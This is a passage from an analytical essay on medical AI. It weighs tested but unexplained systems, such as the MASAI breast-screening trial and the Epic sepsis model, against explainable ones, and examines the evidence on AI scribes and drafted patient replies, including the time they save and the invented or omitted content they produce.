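|---|---|---|
| Nobody can say why his chance is 3% | An explanation | Faithful reasons for the output |
| Nobody asked whether he would want to continue at 3% | A choice | Evidence of his wishes, and a real option to continue |
| The doctors adopted the figure without examining his case | Human review | A doctor who forms and defends her own judgement |
| Doctors had withdrawn treatment from most of the patients behind the figure | Sound data | Less weight on those outcomes, and new tests |

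In the thought experiment, the software's explanation would deal with the first complaint and might help the wife discover the last, but it wouldn't give her husband a choice or make a doctor look at his case again.

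## The case for using unexplained systems that have been tested

A hospital might reasonably accept these losses if an unexplained system made fewer mistakes than the alternatives. Alex John London argued for this ranking of priorities in 2019, and Blackman and Veerapen describe him as the figurehead of one of the two camps in the debate. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. Medicine already relies on treatments whose mechanism nobody fully understands.
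2. Careful trials are better evidence that something works than theories about why it should.
3. A less accurate tool harms patients, because it misses disease or sends healthy people for more tests.
4. So where knowledge of causes is incomplete, as it often is in medicine, demonstrated accuracy should outrank explanation.

Besides lithium, writers whom Blackman and Veerapen quote mention paracetamol, the diabetes drug metformin and gastric bypass surgery.

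The history of medicine also supports the claim about trials. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to smaller operations because they thought breast cancer would return less often if they removed as much tissue as possible. Trials showed that this was false. Doctors also gave some patients drugs to prevent irregular heartbeats after a heart attack, which made sense in theory but increased deaths. *Putting explainable AI in context* quotes London, who writes that "careful empirical validation of an intervention's practical merits is the most important task".

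His conditions are that regulators restrict each system to the specific tasks on which someone has tested it, and that it undergoes trials against usual care before hospitals adopt it and audits afterwards. A vendor's own test on old records wouldn't be enough.

### Trusting a process without seeing inside it

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, argue that a doctor can be justified in believing an output she can't explain. Under their view, *computational reliabilism*, an output deserves belief if it comes from a reliable process, whether or not anyone can follow the steps. Doctors treat laboratory results this way. A doctor may not know how the analyser measures sodium, but she knows that the laboratory calibrates it and checks it against known samples.

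In *Beyond transparency*, Durán (2025) looks for signs of an algorithm's reliability in formal methods, performance measures, the competence of experts and the research culture behind the system. *From understanding to justifying* applies this view to forensic evidence and holds that the process can make occasional errors as long as it is reliable overall.

Durán and Jongsma also argue that explanations can't justify trust in an opaque program. Suppose a second program produces a heat map to explain what the first one did. The doctor needs a reason to believe the heat map, but the second program is opaque too, so she is no better off. This is a good objection to post hoc explanations, but it doesn't apply to CURB-65, because the points that explain its score also produce it.

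Calling a model "reliable overall" raises what philosophers call the generality problem. The invented model in the previous section was right for 90% of all patients but only 50% of transplant patients. When it assesses a transplant patient, the doctor could describe the process as "this model applied to adults" or "this model applied to transplant patients". Her belief is justified under the first description but not the second. A sensible rule is to use the narrowest relevant group with enough test data, but there may be no such group for a patient with a rare condition.

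Durán and Jongsma accept that a justified belief doesn't settle what to do. A doctor may have good grounds to believe that a patient has cancer without having good grounds to start chemotherapy. In *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) reply that a system can blur this distinction. A system's recommendation of chemotherapy may contain a judgement about how much pain a longer life is worth, which neither the doctor nor the patient can question. A reliability test might not reveal that judgement, because the system could very reliably recommend treatment that serves a goal the patient doesn't share.

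### A breast-screening trial with 106,000 women

The best evidence so far for London's argument is probably the MASAI trial of breast screening in southwest Sweden. European screening programmes normally have two radiologists read every mammogram. For half of the women in the trial, an AI system called Transpara first gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10.

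For scores of 8 and above, Transpara also marked suspicious areas. Radiologists in the trial were instructed to read the images before switching on the marks. They made the decisions, but were also instructed to recall women whose scores were in the top 1% unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported how many cancers screening found in each group. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported the main outcome, *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one is due. The counts of interval cancers come from Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

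| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled for more tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The AI group had 83 more recalls and 76 more cancers, so the number of false alarms hardly changed. Radiologists did 44% fewer readings.

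The result for interval cancers is less decisive. The researchers aimed to show that AI support wouldn't increase them by 20% or more. The observed rate was 12% lower, but the plausible range ran from 35% lower to 18% higher. This result narrowly meets the target and doesn't show a reduction, although Lund University's headline was "Fewer missed cancer cases".

The rise in sensitivity also needs careful interpretation, because sensitivity can rise without any fall in interval cancers. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers, or 338 ÷ 420 in the AI group. If AI had found its 76 extra cancers without preventing any interval cancers, sensitivity would still have risen to 78.4% (338 ÷ 431), a rise about two-thirds as large as the actual one.

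Because the trial assigned women at random, both groups should have started with about the same number of cancers, yet 65 more have been found in the AI group. Some of the 65 still undetected in the other group will probably surface later, and others might never have caused harm. The types of cancer are reassuring. Of the 76 extra cancers found at screening, 53 were invasive, and these were mainly small and hadn't reached the lymph nodes. The other 23 were still confined to where they began, but 12 of them were high-grade, and there was no increase in the lowest grade. Later screening rounds would help show whether AI caught cancers early, since fewer should then be left to find in the AI group.

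MASAI is strong evidence that a hospital can benefit from a score that nobody can explain. It isn't evidence for letting such a score decide alone, because radiologists read every mammogram. The trial also didn't compare Transpara with a system that gives reasons. Hernström and colleagues report that it used one make of X-ray machine and 16 radiologists, 14 of whom had more than five years' experience of screening. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, cites two non-randomized studies in which AI support raised detection by 17% and 18%, so the benefit probably extends beyond the trial's four Swedish sites.

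### Where a model differs from a drug

Aspirin is the same chemical in Malmö and Bangkok. Véliz and colleagues point out that its mechanism is also constant over time, whereas many algorithms change as they receive new information. Even when a model never changes, its performance depends on such things as the camera, how staff record symptoms and the mix of patients. A writer quoted by Blackman and Veerapen says that a model's performance can suffer badly in another hospital in the same city.

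The standard example is a Google system that looks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness, in photographs of the eye. It had outperformed expert eye doctors during development. In 2020 Emma Beede and colleagues at Google described its early use in clinics in Thailand. Nurses often had to take the photographs in rooms that they couldn't darken properly, and the system rejected 21% of the first 1,838 images as too poor to grade. Rejecting an image is safer than grading it wrongly, but it meant that some patients may have had to visit a specialist unnecessarily.

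In 2022 Paisan Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues reported a larger Thai study in which the system found about 91% of the patients with sight-threatening disease, compared with about 85% for retina specialists. The model could still be useful in Thailand, then, despite the early trouble, which showed that accuracy on good photographs was a poor guide to performance in clinics that couldn't reliably take them. An explanation beside each output wouldn't have made the rooms dark enough for better photographs.

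Epic, whose software holds many US hospitals' patient records, supplied a model that alerted staff to patients who might develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. Going by Epic's own figures, the model should have ranked a patient with sepsis above one without it 76–83% of the time, but at Michigan it did so 63% of the time. At the recommended setting, it raised alarms in 6,971 stays, only 843 of which involved sepsis. It missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis.

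Epic's model was a weighted sum, a formula that a person can read, although critics often cite the case as a warning about black boxes. Hospitals couldn't inspect the model because Epic kept it secret. The case therefore supports independent testing more than it supports simpler models, and London could fairly reply that hospitals had skipped this step, on which his whole argument depends. *Beyond the algorithm* (Agyei, 2026) examines the Thai and Epic cases as examples of an "accountability vacuum", in which nobody is clearly responsible for validating, monitoring and correcting a system.

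Blackman and Veerapen argue that the worry about new settings concerns the quality of the model and its training data, which a developer can disclose without explaining any output. This is correct but incomplete, because a buyer who knew everything about Google's training photographs would still have had to consider the lighting in her own clinics.

The analogy with drugs has some value, since drugs also work differently in patients unlike those in the trials. But doctors often know enough about a drug to anticipate the difference. Once researchers learned that aspirin makes blood clot less easily, a surgeon could see why it might be risky before an operation, without waiting for a trial in her own hospital. She has no similar knowledge of an unexplained model, so it needs more local testing than a drug does.

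### Accurate outputs and healthier patients

London's third premise moves from accuracy to harm, and several things have to happen in between. Suppose a model flags 90 of 100 patients with sepsis. Nurses act on half of the alarms, half of the patients they act on were not already receiving treatment, and earlier treatment saves one in five of those. The model then saves 90 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 4.5 patients. If engineers improve it so that it flags 95, it saves 4.75. If nurses instead act on 70% of the original alarms, it saves 6.3. (All of these figures are invented.)

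In the Copenhagen trial of emergency calls that Hildt describes, the network's better detection didn't significantly help the dispatchers.

A more accurate tool can do harm if it finds disease that didn't need treatment. Véliz and colleagues imagine an algorithm that correctly rates cancers as more serious in patients who live near a toxic factory. Five years later the factory closes and the extra risk disappears, but the algorithm's ratings don't change, and some of these patients have surgery for tumours that would never have hurt them. Hardly anyone would notice, because a patient who recovers from an unnecessary operation looks like a success. Véliz and colleagues say that only randomised trials can reveal such overtreatment, but a trial that ended before the factory closed would miss it. A faithful list of the factors behind the output might reveal it, because someone could see that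 the algorithm was using the postcode and remember that the factory had closed.

None of this justifies preferring less accurate tools. If staff respond to two models' outputs in the same way, the model that is right more often is better for patients. This holds when the model is more accurate for the patients being treated and the staff's response to the outputs doesn't cancel out the advantage.

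### Whether explanation costs accuracy

London's conclusion matters most if hospitals have to choose between accuracy and explanation. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that they usually don't. She says that an interpretable model can in principle replace an opaque one, and that hospitals shouldn't use black boxes for high-stakes decisions. She thinks many models that seem superior fit the data sets researchers use for comparison too closely, and that simpler models may work better in new settings.

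There is good evidence that interpretable models can match the accuracy of more complex ones when the inputs are a table of meaningful variables. Caruana's team built a readable model of pneumonia risk that was slightly more accurate than two more complex methods. Scans are harder because a pixel has no medical meaning, so someone has to build the meaningful parts first. *Putting explainable AI in context* reports London's reply that interpretable models often take far longer to train. The extra time is a burden on developers, but it isn't evidence that the finished models are less accurate.

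Blackman and Veerapen try to settle the matter by logic. The explainable models are a subset of all possible models, and the best member of a subset can't beat the best member of the whole set:

best result among explainable models ≤ best result among all models

So requiring an explanation can never improve the best available result, and may worsen it. They correctly call this a mathematical truth, but acknowledge that a particular explainable model may outperform a particular opaque one.

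But the inequality applies only to "the best of all possible models", and a hospital has to buy one that a team found with limited data. Suppose a team tests 1,000 models on 50 cancers, and each model would find 80% of cancers in the long run. If the models' errors are unrelated, the luckiest will probably find at least 48 of the 50, so the team will believe that its sensitivity is at least 96%. The more models the team tests, the more luck is likely to inflate the best score. Blackman and Veerapen reply that developers can control this by holding back some of the data for testing. That reduces the effect of luck, but if the data come from the same hospital, it doesn't show how well the model will work for patients elsewhere.

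Here is an invented comparison of two models, each tested on 100 cancers at the hospital that supplied the training data and 100 at another hospital.

| Cancers found out of 100 (invented) | At home | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Opaque model | 90 | 78 |
| Interpretable model | 85 | 85 |

A team that can test only at its own hospital will choose the opaque model. At the other hospital, that model finds seven fewer cancers in every hundred than the interpretable one. If more than about 42% of cancers occur there, the interpretable model finds more in total. The inequality still holds, because some opaque model might find 92 of every hundred cancers at both hospitals, but the team doesn't have that model and couldn't identify it by testing only at its own hospital.

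The results could easily have been the opposite. Epic's weighted sum performed badly outside the hospitals where it was developed, and readable models can also learn misleading patterns, as the asthma rule showed. But an interpretable model has the advantage that someone can read it and object to a suspicious term before any data arrive from a second hospital. A team should therefore build both kinds and test them at several sites. London's argument applies if the opaque model is still clearly better, but if the two perform about equally, there is little reason to give up the explanation.

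### Language models and moving targets

Transpara only scores mammograms, and researchers can eventually check every score against the cancer registry. London's argument fits LLMs less well, because he would restrict a system to the tasks it has been tested on, and a general-purpose LLM has no fixed list of tasks. A doctor can ask it about a drug dose in the morning and a rare syndrome in the afternoon, so almost every question is like an untested use of a drug.

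Another problem is that a system may be updated before its trial is finished. MASAI enrolled its first women in April 2021 and its main result appeared in 2026, and even Transpara changed in that time. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares the trial's version, 1.7, with version 2.1 on past mammograms. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%, but did no better on interval cancers (44.5% against 45.0%). Because both versions rate mammograms for signs of cancer on the same scale, researchers could check the update without another trial of 106,000 women, although the check doesn't show how radiologists respond to the new scores. An LLM has no single score to compare, and an update may improve its advice on infections but worsen its advice on doses for children.

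Some trials have tested LLM advice in real care. In 2025 Penda Health, which runs clinics in Nairobi, and OpenAI reported on a tool that read clinicians' notes during a visit and warned of possible mistakes. The study covered 39,849 visits at 15 clinics and compared clinicians who had the tool with those who didn't. Doctors who reviewed a sample of the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had it.

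This is the most encouraging evidence for LLM advice in ordinary practice, but it is weaker than MASAI's. The reviewers judged written records, so care could have looked better than it was if the tool prompted clinicians to write fuller notes. OpenAI also helped run the study, which tested its own product. Patients' reports of whether they felt better didn't differ significantly between the groups. However, most people who visit a primary care clinic recover anyway, so a small benefit would be hard to detect.

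Another randomised trial, conducted in real consultations, tested a chatbot that patients used before seeing a specialist. Its main measures were the length of the consultation and how doctors and patients rated it. These outcomes matter, but they don't show whether the diagnosis was right or whether the patient recovered.

A study without real patients shows why an LLM's score when tested alone can't replace trials with patients. In 2025 Andrew Bean and colleagues at the University of Oxford gave 1,298 people in the UK written medical scenarios. When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to LLMs, the models named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. People who used the same models named one in under 35% of cases, and did no better than people who used whatever sources they liked. Those using the models often left out important details or failed to pick the right suggestion from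 the conversation.

London's argument can apply to a particular version of an LLM that does a defined job, such as checking notes for errors in a primary care clinic. A trial of that use gives little support for using the same model to advise on intensive care, and even less for using a newer model.

### What testing and monitoring would have to show

For a system that affects diagnosis or treatment, the main evidence should be a trial against usual care, with the staff who will use it. The trial should count missed disease, false alarms and unnecessary treatment separately, and follow patients long enough for mistakes to appear. It also has to be large. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the increase in cancers found in the MASAI trial wasn't yet statistically significant after 80,033 women.

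Each hospital then needs to check the system on its own patients. Staff can start by recording the software's outputs without acting on them. This works quickly for common conditions, but for breast cancer, a hospital with MASAI's rates would have to screen about 13,000 women and wait two years to accumulate 100 cancers. If the model found 78 of them, its true detection rate could plausibly be from about 69% to 85%, so the hospital still couldn't be sure that the model was worse than the invented interpretable one. Small hospitals will have to pool their results.

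Interval cancers are also too rare to show quickly whether a model is failing after a hospital adopts it. A hospital that screens 10,000 women a year would expect about 18 at the rate in MASAI's group without AI. A rise to 24 in one year might be due to chance or a failing model, and staff would learn of some cases two years late. In the meantime, they can watch other figures, such as the share of mammograms that get Transpara's top score, which its makers calibrated to be about a tenth. If a new X-ray machine pushed that share to 14%, the hospital could see the change within a month. The change would be a good reason to check the model's accuracy, though it wouldn't prove that accuracy had fallen.

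*When the Algorithm Speaks First* describes an account by Ferrario and colleagues in which trusting a medical algorithm means relying on it while monitoring less closely what makes it reliable. By that definition, even a well-tested model should be relied on more than trusted, because the patients, machines and software version can all change after the test, and each change weakens the evidence from it.

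The trial should determine the limits on a system's use. The hospital should write down which patients, tasks and software version the evidence covers, and who has the authority to switch the system off. An update should at least trigger a comparison on stored cases, and a new task should need its own trial. Staff also have to be able to work without the system. In MASAI, software failures left 342 mammograms in the AI group without a score, and those women received the standard reading by two radiologists. A hospital that had cut its radiology staff to match the 44% reduction in reading workload might not be able to provide that standard reading.

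## The argument for administrative use, tested on notes, summaries and messages

A trial on the scale of MASAI takes years, and few hospitals would wait for one before letting software draft a clinic letter. The usual justification is that such work is administrative. Rogoff and Ivashenka (2026), in *The limits of large language models in clinical practice*, recommend language models for "structured, lower-risk support tasks". Their examples include discharge summaries, referral letters, patient instructions and summaries of long records, as long as clinicians review and edit every output. The argument behind this advice has four premises:

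1. An error in administrative work does less harm than an error in diagnosis or treatment.
2. A person can check the output against a source, such as a recording of the visit, without knowing how the model produced it.
3. Once someone finds an error, they can reverse it.
4. The software saves clinicians a real amount of time.

If all four are true, hospitals can use LLMs for this work even though nobody can explain their outputs.

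The second premise matters most. If a draft note reads "takes bisoprolol 5 mg daily", a doctor can compare it with the recording or the pill bottle, and knowing which weights produced the words would add nothing. The argument therefore depends on whether clinicians have a source to check against and whether they use it.

### Four questions in place of a label

We can judge how dangerous a mistake would be by asking how severe it could be, how easily someone would notice it, whether it can be undone, and how many people it would affect. The label "administrative" is a poor guide to that danger because it describes whose job a task used to be.

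| Task | Severity | Noticing the error | Undoing it | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment reminder | Usually low | Easy, at the latest when the patient doesn't arrive | Rebook | One patient, or thousands if the template is wrong |
| Visit note | Low to very high (a missing allergy) | Possible for the doctor who was there | Easy until someone acts on it or copies it | One patient, through every later reader |
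| Record summary | Low to very high | Hard without reading the record | Easy until someone acts on it | One patient per summary |
| Drafted reply to a patient | Low to very high (advice to wait) | Possible before sending, hard for the patient afterwards | Impossible once a delay has done harm | One patient per message |

A doctor who signs a visit note took part in the visit, but a doctor usually asks for a record summary because she hasn't read the record, even though the two kinds of text look alike. For every task in the table, a fault in widely used software can also recur in every clinic that bought it, whereas a tired clerk's mistakes vary from day to day.

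Raghupathi divides tasks into *clinical reasoning* and *clinical function*. Reasoning covers diagnosis, treatment choice, prognosis and risk assessment, in which a clinician weighs several considerations and is accountable for the result. Function covers operational work such as scheduling, managing supply chains, maintaining equipment, calibrating sensors and cleaning up images before anyone reads them. He wants full explanations for reasoning tasks but only performance checks and monitoring for function tasks, since a poor appointment time inconveniences a patient without directly harming her. To classify a system, he asks how much authority its output has over care, whether its errors are reversible, and how regulators classify it.

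This scheme and the four questions both consider reversibility, and authority over care is a rough guide to severity. But the scheme leaves out how easily people would notice an error and how far it would spread, and considering these changes the grade of some of Raghupathi's examples. Software that cleans up an image could smooth away a small tumour without the radiologist knowing. A badly calibrated oxygen sensor could mislead staff about every patient who uses it. Neither task is low-stakes, though Raghupathi is right that testing would help more than explanations in both cases.

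Notes fit the scheme worst. Raghupathi counts automated documentation as low-stakes but leaves it out of his examples when he defines clinical function. *For the record*, a review of voice software in dentistry and wider healthcare, notes that turning a conversation into a record "requires judgment" about what is clinically relevant and what can safely be left out. By Raghupathi's definition, that judgment is at least partly reasoning. The roadmap by Mesinovic and colleagues has a similar problem, since it puts discharge summaries in a lower risk class than appointment summaries, although the next doctor may base treatment on a discharge summary.

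### How much time AI note-taking saves

The best evidence on time is for *ambient scribes*, which record a visit and draft a note for the clinician to edit and sign. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) reports a two-month trial at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), where researchers randomly assigned 238 physicians to one of two scribes, Microsoft's DAX Copilot or Nabla, or to their usual methods. *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (Afshar and Baumann, 2026) describes a 24-week trial at University of Wisconsin clinics. Its 66 clinicians received a scribe called Abridge in three randomly ordered waves, and those still waiting served as a comparison. The Wisconsin figures below come from Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial*.

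| | DAX (UCLA) | Nabla (UCLA) | Abridge (Wisconsin) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time spent on notes | 1.7% less | 9.5% less | 22 minutes a day less |
| Plausible range | 9.4% less to 5.9% more | 1.8% to 17.2% less | 10 to 33 minutes less |
| Change in exhaustion score | −0.32 (scale 0–4) | −0.23 (scale 0–4) | −0.44 (scale 1–5, includes disengagement) |

UCLA's physicians used the scribes in only about a third of visits. If all the time Nabla saved came from those visits, it cut note-writing time for them by roughly a third, though physicians presumably chose visits that suited the software. Physicians used DAX slightly more often, but it didn't clearly save time, so a hospital can't assume that one product's result applies to another.

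Healthcare Purchasing News' *Trial Finds Ambient AI Notetaking Reduces Healthcare Practitioner Burnout* reports a larger saving in Wisconsin, saying the software cut documentation by 30 minutes a day. That matches the trial's figure for a different outcome, work outside normal hours. When the researchers removed the highest 3% of observations for that outcome, the reduction shrank to about 11 minutes and was no longer statistically significant, while the saving on notes was much more robust.

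A larger study without random assignment found results in the same direction. According to *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice*, Rotenstein and colleagues followed 8,581 clinicians at five US academic centres, and 1,809 of them adopted AI scribes. Adopters spent 16 fewer minutes on documentation for every eight scheduled hours. ReachMD's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest EHR Time Reductions* (2026) reports that their after-hours work didn't change significantly and that the study didn't assess note quality.

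The effect on burnout may be more valuable than the time saved. In *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout*, the share of clinicians with burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8% after 30 days with a scribe. That study wasn't randomized, but both trials also found improvements. Rebecca Mishuris, one of Rotenstein's co-authors, says in Mass General Brigham's *AI scribes linked to modest reductions in EHR documentation time* that such modest time savings are unlikely to fully account for changes in burnout. Clinicians interviewed by the Wisconsin team said they paid more attention to the patient and felt less mental strain. Expectations may also have affected the results, because the clinicians rated themselves and knew whether they had the software.

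The systematic review *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI* is more cautious than the individual studies. It rates the evidence for time savings as low certainty. For burnout, its prediction intervals, the ranges in which a new study's result would probably fall, include the possibility of no benefit.

Hospitals can also save money. Afshar and Baumann report that the number of Wisconsin clinicians using remote human scribes fell from 250 to 35, which cut costs by $4.4 million. A clinician who switches from a human scribe to software may save no time. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* describes a human scribe programme that had already cut documentation time by 36% at two emergency departments.

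A modest version of the fourth premise is therefore true. A good scribe probably saves a clinician about 15 to 20 minutes a day and may make the work less tiring. Whether that justifies its use depends on what gets into the notes.

### Inventions, omissions and altered words

A scribe can make errors when it transcribes speech or when it turns the transcript into a note. In a 2024 study by Allison Koenecke and colleagues, OpenAI's speech-recognition software, Whisper, added phrases or whole sentences that nobody had spoken in about 1% of audio samples. The recordings weren't of medical visits, but vendors have built medical scribes on Whisper.

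Some errors are strange enough to notice at a glance. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* reports Dutch examples in which the stomach drug pantoprazole became *plantenzorg* ("plant care") and the heart drug nebivolol became a statement that the patient reported having no fun. It also reports that the line "Advice: continue chemotherapy" appeared in the note of a patient who had only described a history of cancer. That error is more dangerous because it reads like ordinary medical advice.

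*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* summarises the largest count, by Asgari and colleagues, in which clinicians examined 12,999 sentences from LLM-written notes. The clinicians found inventions at a rate of 1.47% and omissions at a rate of 3.45%, and judged 44% of the inventions serious enough to affect diagnosis or management.

Those percentages sound small because they are per sentence. They imply about one serious invention in every 155 sentences, or roughly one for every eight notes if a note has 20 sentences. A commercial product may well do better, because the figures combine 18 experimental set-ups and a hospital would use only the best. Errors may also cluster in a few notes.

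Other studies also found omissions to be more common than inventions. *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care* found that scribes most often left out patients' social circumstances, normal findings and symptoms that patients had reported. Inventions could include plausible diagnoses that nobody had discussed. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, ten physicians gave 147 sets of comments on AI summaries of patients' records. Most of the feedback was positive, and complaints were more often about missing or confusing information than about inventions. One summary listed a patient's aortic stenosis, a narrowing of a heart valve, as "severe" when it was "moderate" in the record. The difference matters because severe stenosis may require a new valve.

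*Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* lists the errors that reviewers found in summaries by a GPT model. The most frequent type, with 15 cases, is partly a product of the experiment, because the model filled in words that the researchers had blacked out for privacy. The other types could also occur in ordinary use. Eleven summaries or passages included invented follow-up arrangements, and seven included invented advice on when to return to hospital. A doctor who reads that a patient has already received this advice has no reason to repeat it. Two more reported a negative result as positive on an eye-movement test that helps to distinguish a stroke from an inner-ear problem.

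### Drafted replies to patients

Patients now send their doctors large numbers of messages through hospital websites, and some record systems use an LLM to draft the replies. In 2024 Shan Chen, Danielle Bitterman and colleagues had GPT-4 answer 100 invented messages from cancer patients. Radiation oncologists judged most of the drafts safe, but in about 7% of their assessments they thought sending the draft unedited could cause severe harm, and in one case death. The most common danger was a draft that misjudged how urgently the patient needed care.

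A drafted reply that tells a patient how soon to seek care is a triage decision, which people would consider clinical rather than administrative if a nurse made it over the telephone. If a patient with chest tightness asks whether to worry and the draft suggests mentioning it at the next appointment, the draft has the same effect as a wrong diagnosis.

The oncologists' edited replies also resembled the drafts. The edited replies had a median length of 160 words, close to the drafts' 169, while the replies oncologists wrote themselves had a median of 34. This similarity suggests that the drafts largely determined what patients would be told, though longer replies may be kinder and more informative.

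The evidence that drafts save time is weaker for messages than for notes. Patricia Garcia and colleagues found in 2024 that clinicians at Stanford used drafts for about a fifth of replies and spent no less time on messages, although they reported less strain. In the same year, Ming Tai-Seale and colleagues found that clinicians at the University of California San Diego spent 22% longer reading messages, wrote 18% longer replies and took no less time to reply. The fourth premise therefore fails for messages, and the case rests on lower strain and perhaps better replies.

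### Whether reviewers catch the errors

Rogoff and Ivashenka warn that the smoother the language, "the easier it is to miss the mistake". Joshua Biro and colleagues measured the problem in a simulation published in 2025. Twenty primary care physicians answered patients' messages with the help of AI drafts, four of which contained planted errors. On average the physicians missed about two-thirds of the errors, and they sent more than a third of the faulty drafts unedited. The experiment was small, and the physicians may have been less careful than usual because no real patient was at risk, or more careful because they knew that researchers would read their replies.

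Studies of notes seldom measure how many errors physicians miss. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, 31 physicians produced 7,545 notes with an AI scribe and rated 356 of them for errors and possible harm. These ratings include only the errors that a physician noticed. UCLA's physicians reported that clinically significant inaccuracies occurred "occasionally", a measure with the same limitation. The first study also used the vendor's figure for how much of each note physicians edited, but physicians might edit little either because the drafts were good or because they didn't read them carefully.

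Omissions are harder to catch than inventions. A doctor can find an invention by checking whether each sentence in the note is true, but to find an omission she has to recall the visit without relying on the note. Suppose a doctor asks a patient with a sore throat, "Are you allergic to any antibiotics?" and the patient answers "mm-hm". If the software ignores the sound, the note may not mention allergies but still read as a complete account of the visit.

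Checking a note for omissions takes much longer than checking it for inventions. To look for inventions, a doctor reads the note, which takes just over a minute for 300 words at 250 words a minute. To look for omissions, the doctor has to read the transcript. A 15-minute conversation at 150 words a minute produces 2,250 words, which take nine minutes to read. For 20 visits a day, checking for inventions would take about 24 minutes and checking for omissions would take three hours. Doctors rely on memory instead of the transcript, and memory works best immediately after the visit.

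Mesinovic and colleagues ask for "basic traceability" in administrative tasks. An AI scribe could provide it by linking each sentence of the note to the words in the conversation that support it. These links would help readers find fabricated statements faster, but would not reveal what the note left out.

The source may also be gone. In 2024 the Associated Press reported that Nabla, one of the two scribes in the UCLA trial, erased the original audio for data safety. Hospitals have good reasons not to keep recordings of private conversations, but without them, the only way to check what someone said is to rely on the patient's and doctor's memories. The source of a record summary survives, but a doctor who reads all of it doesn't need the summary.

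The second and fourth premises are therefore in tension. In the simulation study *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation*, a scribe cut the share of a visit that clinicians spent on documentation from 36.3% to 11.2%, but the visits were not significantly shorter overall, and clinicians needed extra time to review and edit the drafts. The physician Rebecca Andrews says in TechTarget's *AI scribe note quality under question as adoption grows* that the saved time "has now been replaced with the time that's required to review". The randomised trials suggest that she overstates the case, because clinicians still saved some time after whatever review they did. But a clinician who skims a draft saves more time than one who checks it, and the trials' time records can't show whether clinicians saved time because the drafts were good or because they read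 them carelessly.

### From one note to a million

The number of serious errors that remain after review depends on the number of notes N, the share with a serious error e, and the share of those errors that reviewers catch, c:

uncorrected errors = N × e × (1 − c)

Suppose that one note in 200 contains a serious error and that reviewers catch 80% of these errors (both figures are invented). A million notes would then contain 5,000 serious errors. Reviewers would correct 4,000, and 1,000 would stay in patients' records. If reviewers caught only a third, as physicians in Biro's study did with messages, about 3,300 would stay.

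A million notes is a realistic number. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* cites a project in which scribes assisted with more than 300,000 visits in ten weeks. At that pace, they would produce a million notes in about eight months. A doctor who signs 4,000 notes a year would let through about four serious errors at the 80% rate, and might never learn of any of them.

Monitoring is unlikely to reveal these errors unless it checks the content of the notes. Afshar and Baumann point out that a vendor can update a scribe without notice, so the version in week 15 may differ from the one in week 2. Their team checked documentation and usage figures over rolling two-week periods for sudden changes. That could expose an update that slowed clinicians down, but it would probably miss one that left allergies out of notes, because a note with a missing allergy takes no longer to sign than a complete one.

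The Wisconsin team also used a language model to score the quality of 7,966 notes, a method their slides call "LLM-as-a-Judge". The notes averaged 4.44 out of 5 for accuracy and 4.57 for thoroughness. This method makes it practical to check thousands of notes, but it uses one black box to assess another, so someone has to test how many omissions the scoring model fails to detect.

### How a wrong note becomes evidence

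Later doctors read notes to decide what to do, so an error in a note can spread beyond it, contrary to the assumption behind the first and third premises. A surgeon planning a hip operation might read the summary that misreported moderate aortic stenosis as severe and postpone the operation, or an anaesthetist might change the drugs. Both would have reasoned correctly from the record, but the mistake would have affected treatment even though no software recommended anything.

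An invented reason can mislead as much as an invented fact. *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries* describes a simulated record whose AI summary attributed a decision to increase a diabetes drug to "worsening control". The doctor had actually raised the dose because the patient tolerated the starting dose, and the repeat blood test hadn't yet taken place. A later doctor who believed the summary might add a second drug to treat a deterioration that nobody had measured.

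Copying makes an error look better supported. Suppose a diagnosis is as likely to be right as wrong before anyone examines the patient, and each doctor who examines her judges correctly 90% of the time. If three doctors independently reach the same diagnosis, the chance that it is right is:

0.9³ / (0.9³ + 0.1³) = 99.9%

If one doctor made the diagnosis and software copied it into two later notes, the chance is still 90%. Neither a person nor another model that sees the diagnosis three times in the record can easily tell the two situations apart, and the hint experiments showed that some models readily adopt an answer they are given.

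Once an error has been copied from a note, correcting the original isn't enough, because the error may also be in a referral letter, another hospital's record and a summary that someone has already read. An error is easy to correct in the minutes before a doctor signs the note and harder with each copy. Its effects may be impossible to reverse once a patient has taken the wrong drug. Notes also support billing and insurers' coverage decisions, so an error can affect those too.

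### The errors in notes that people write

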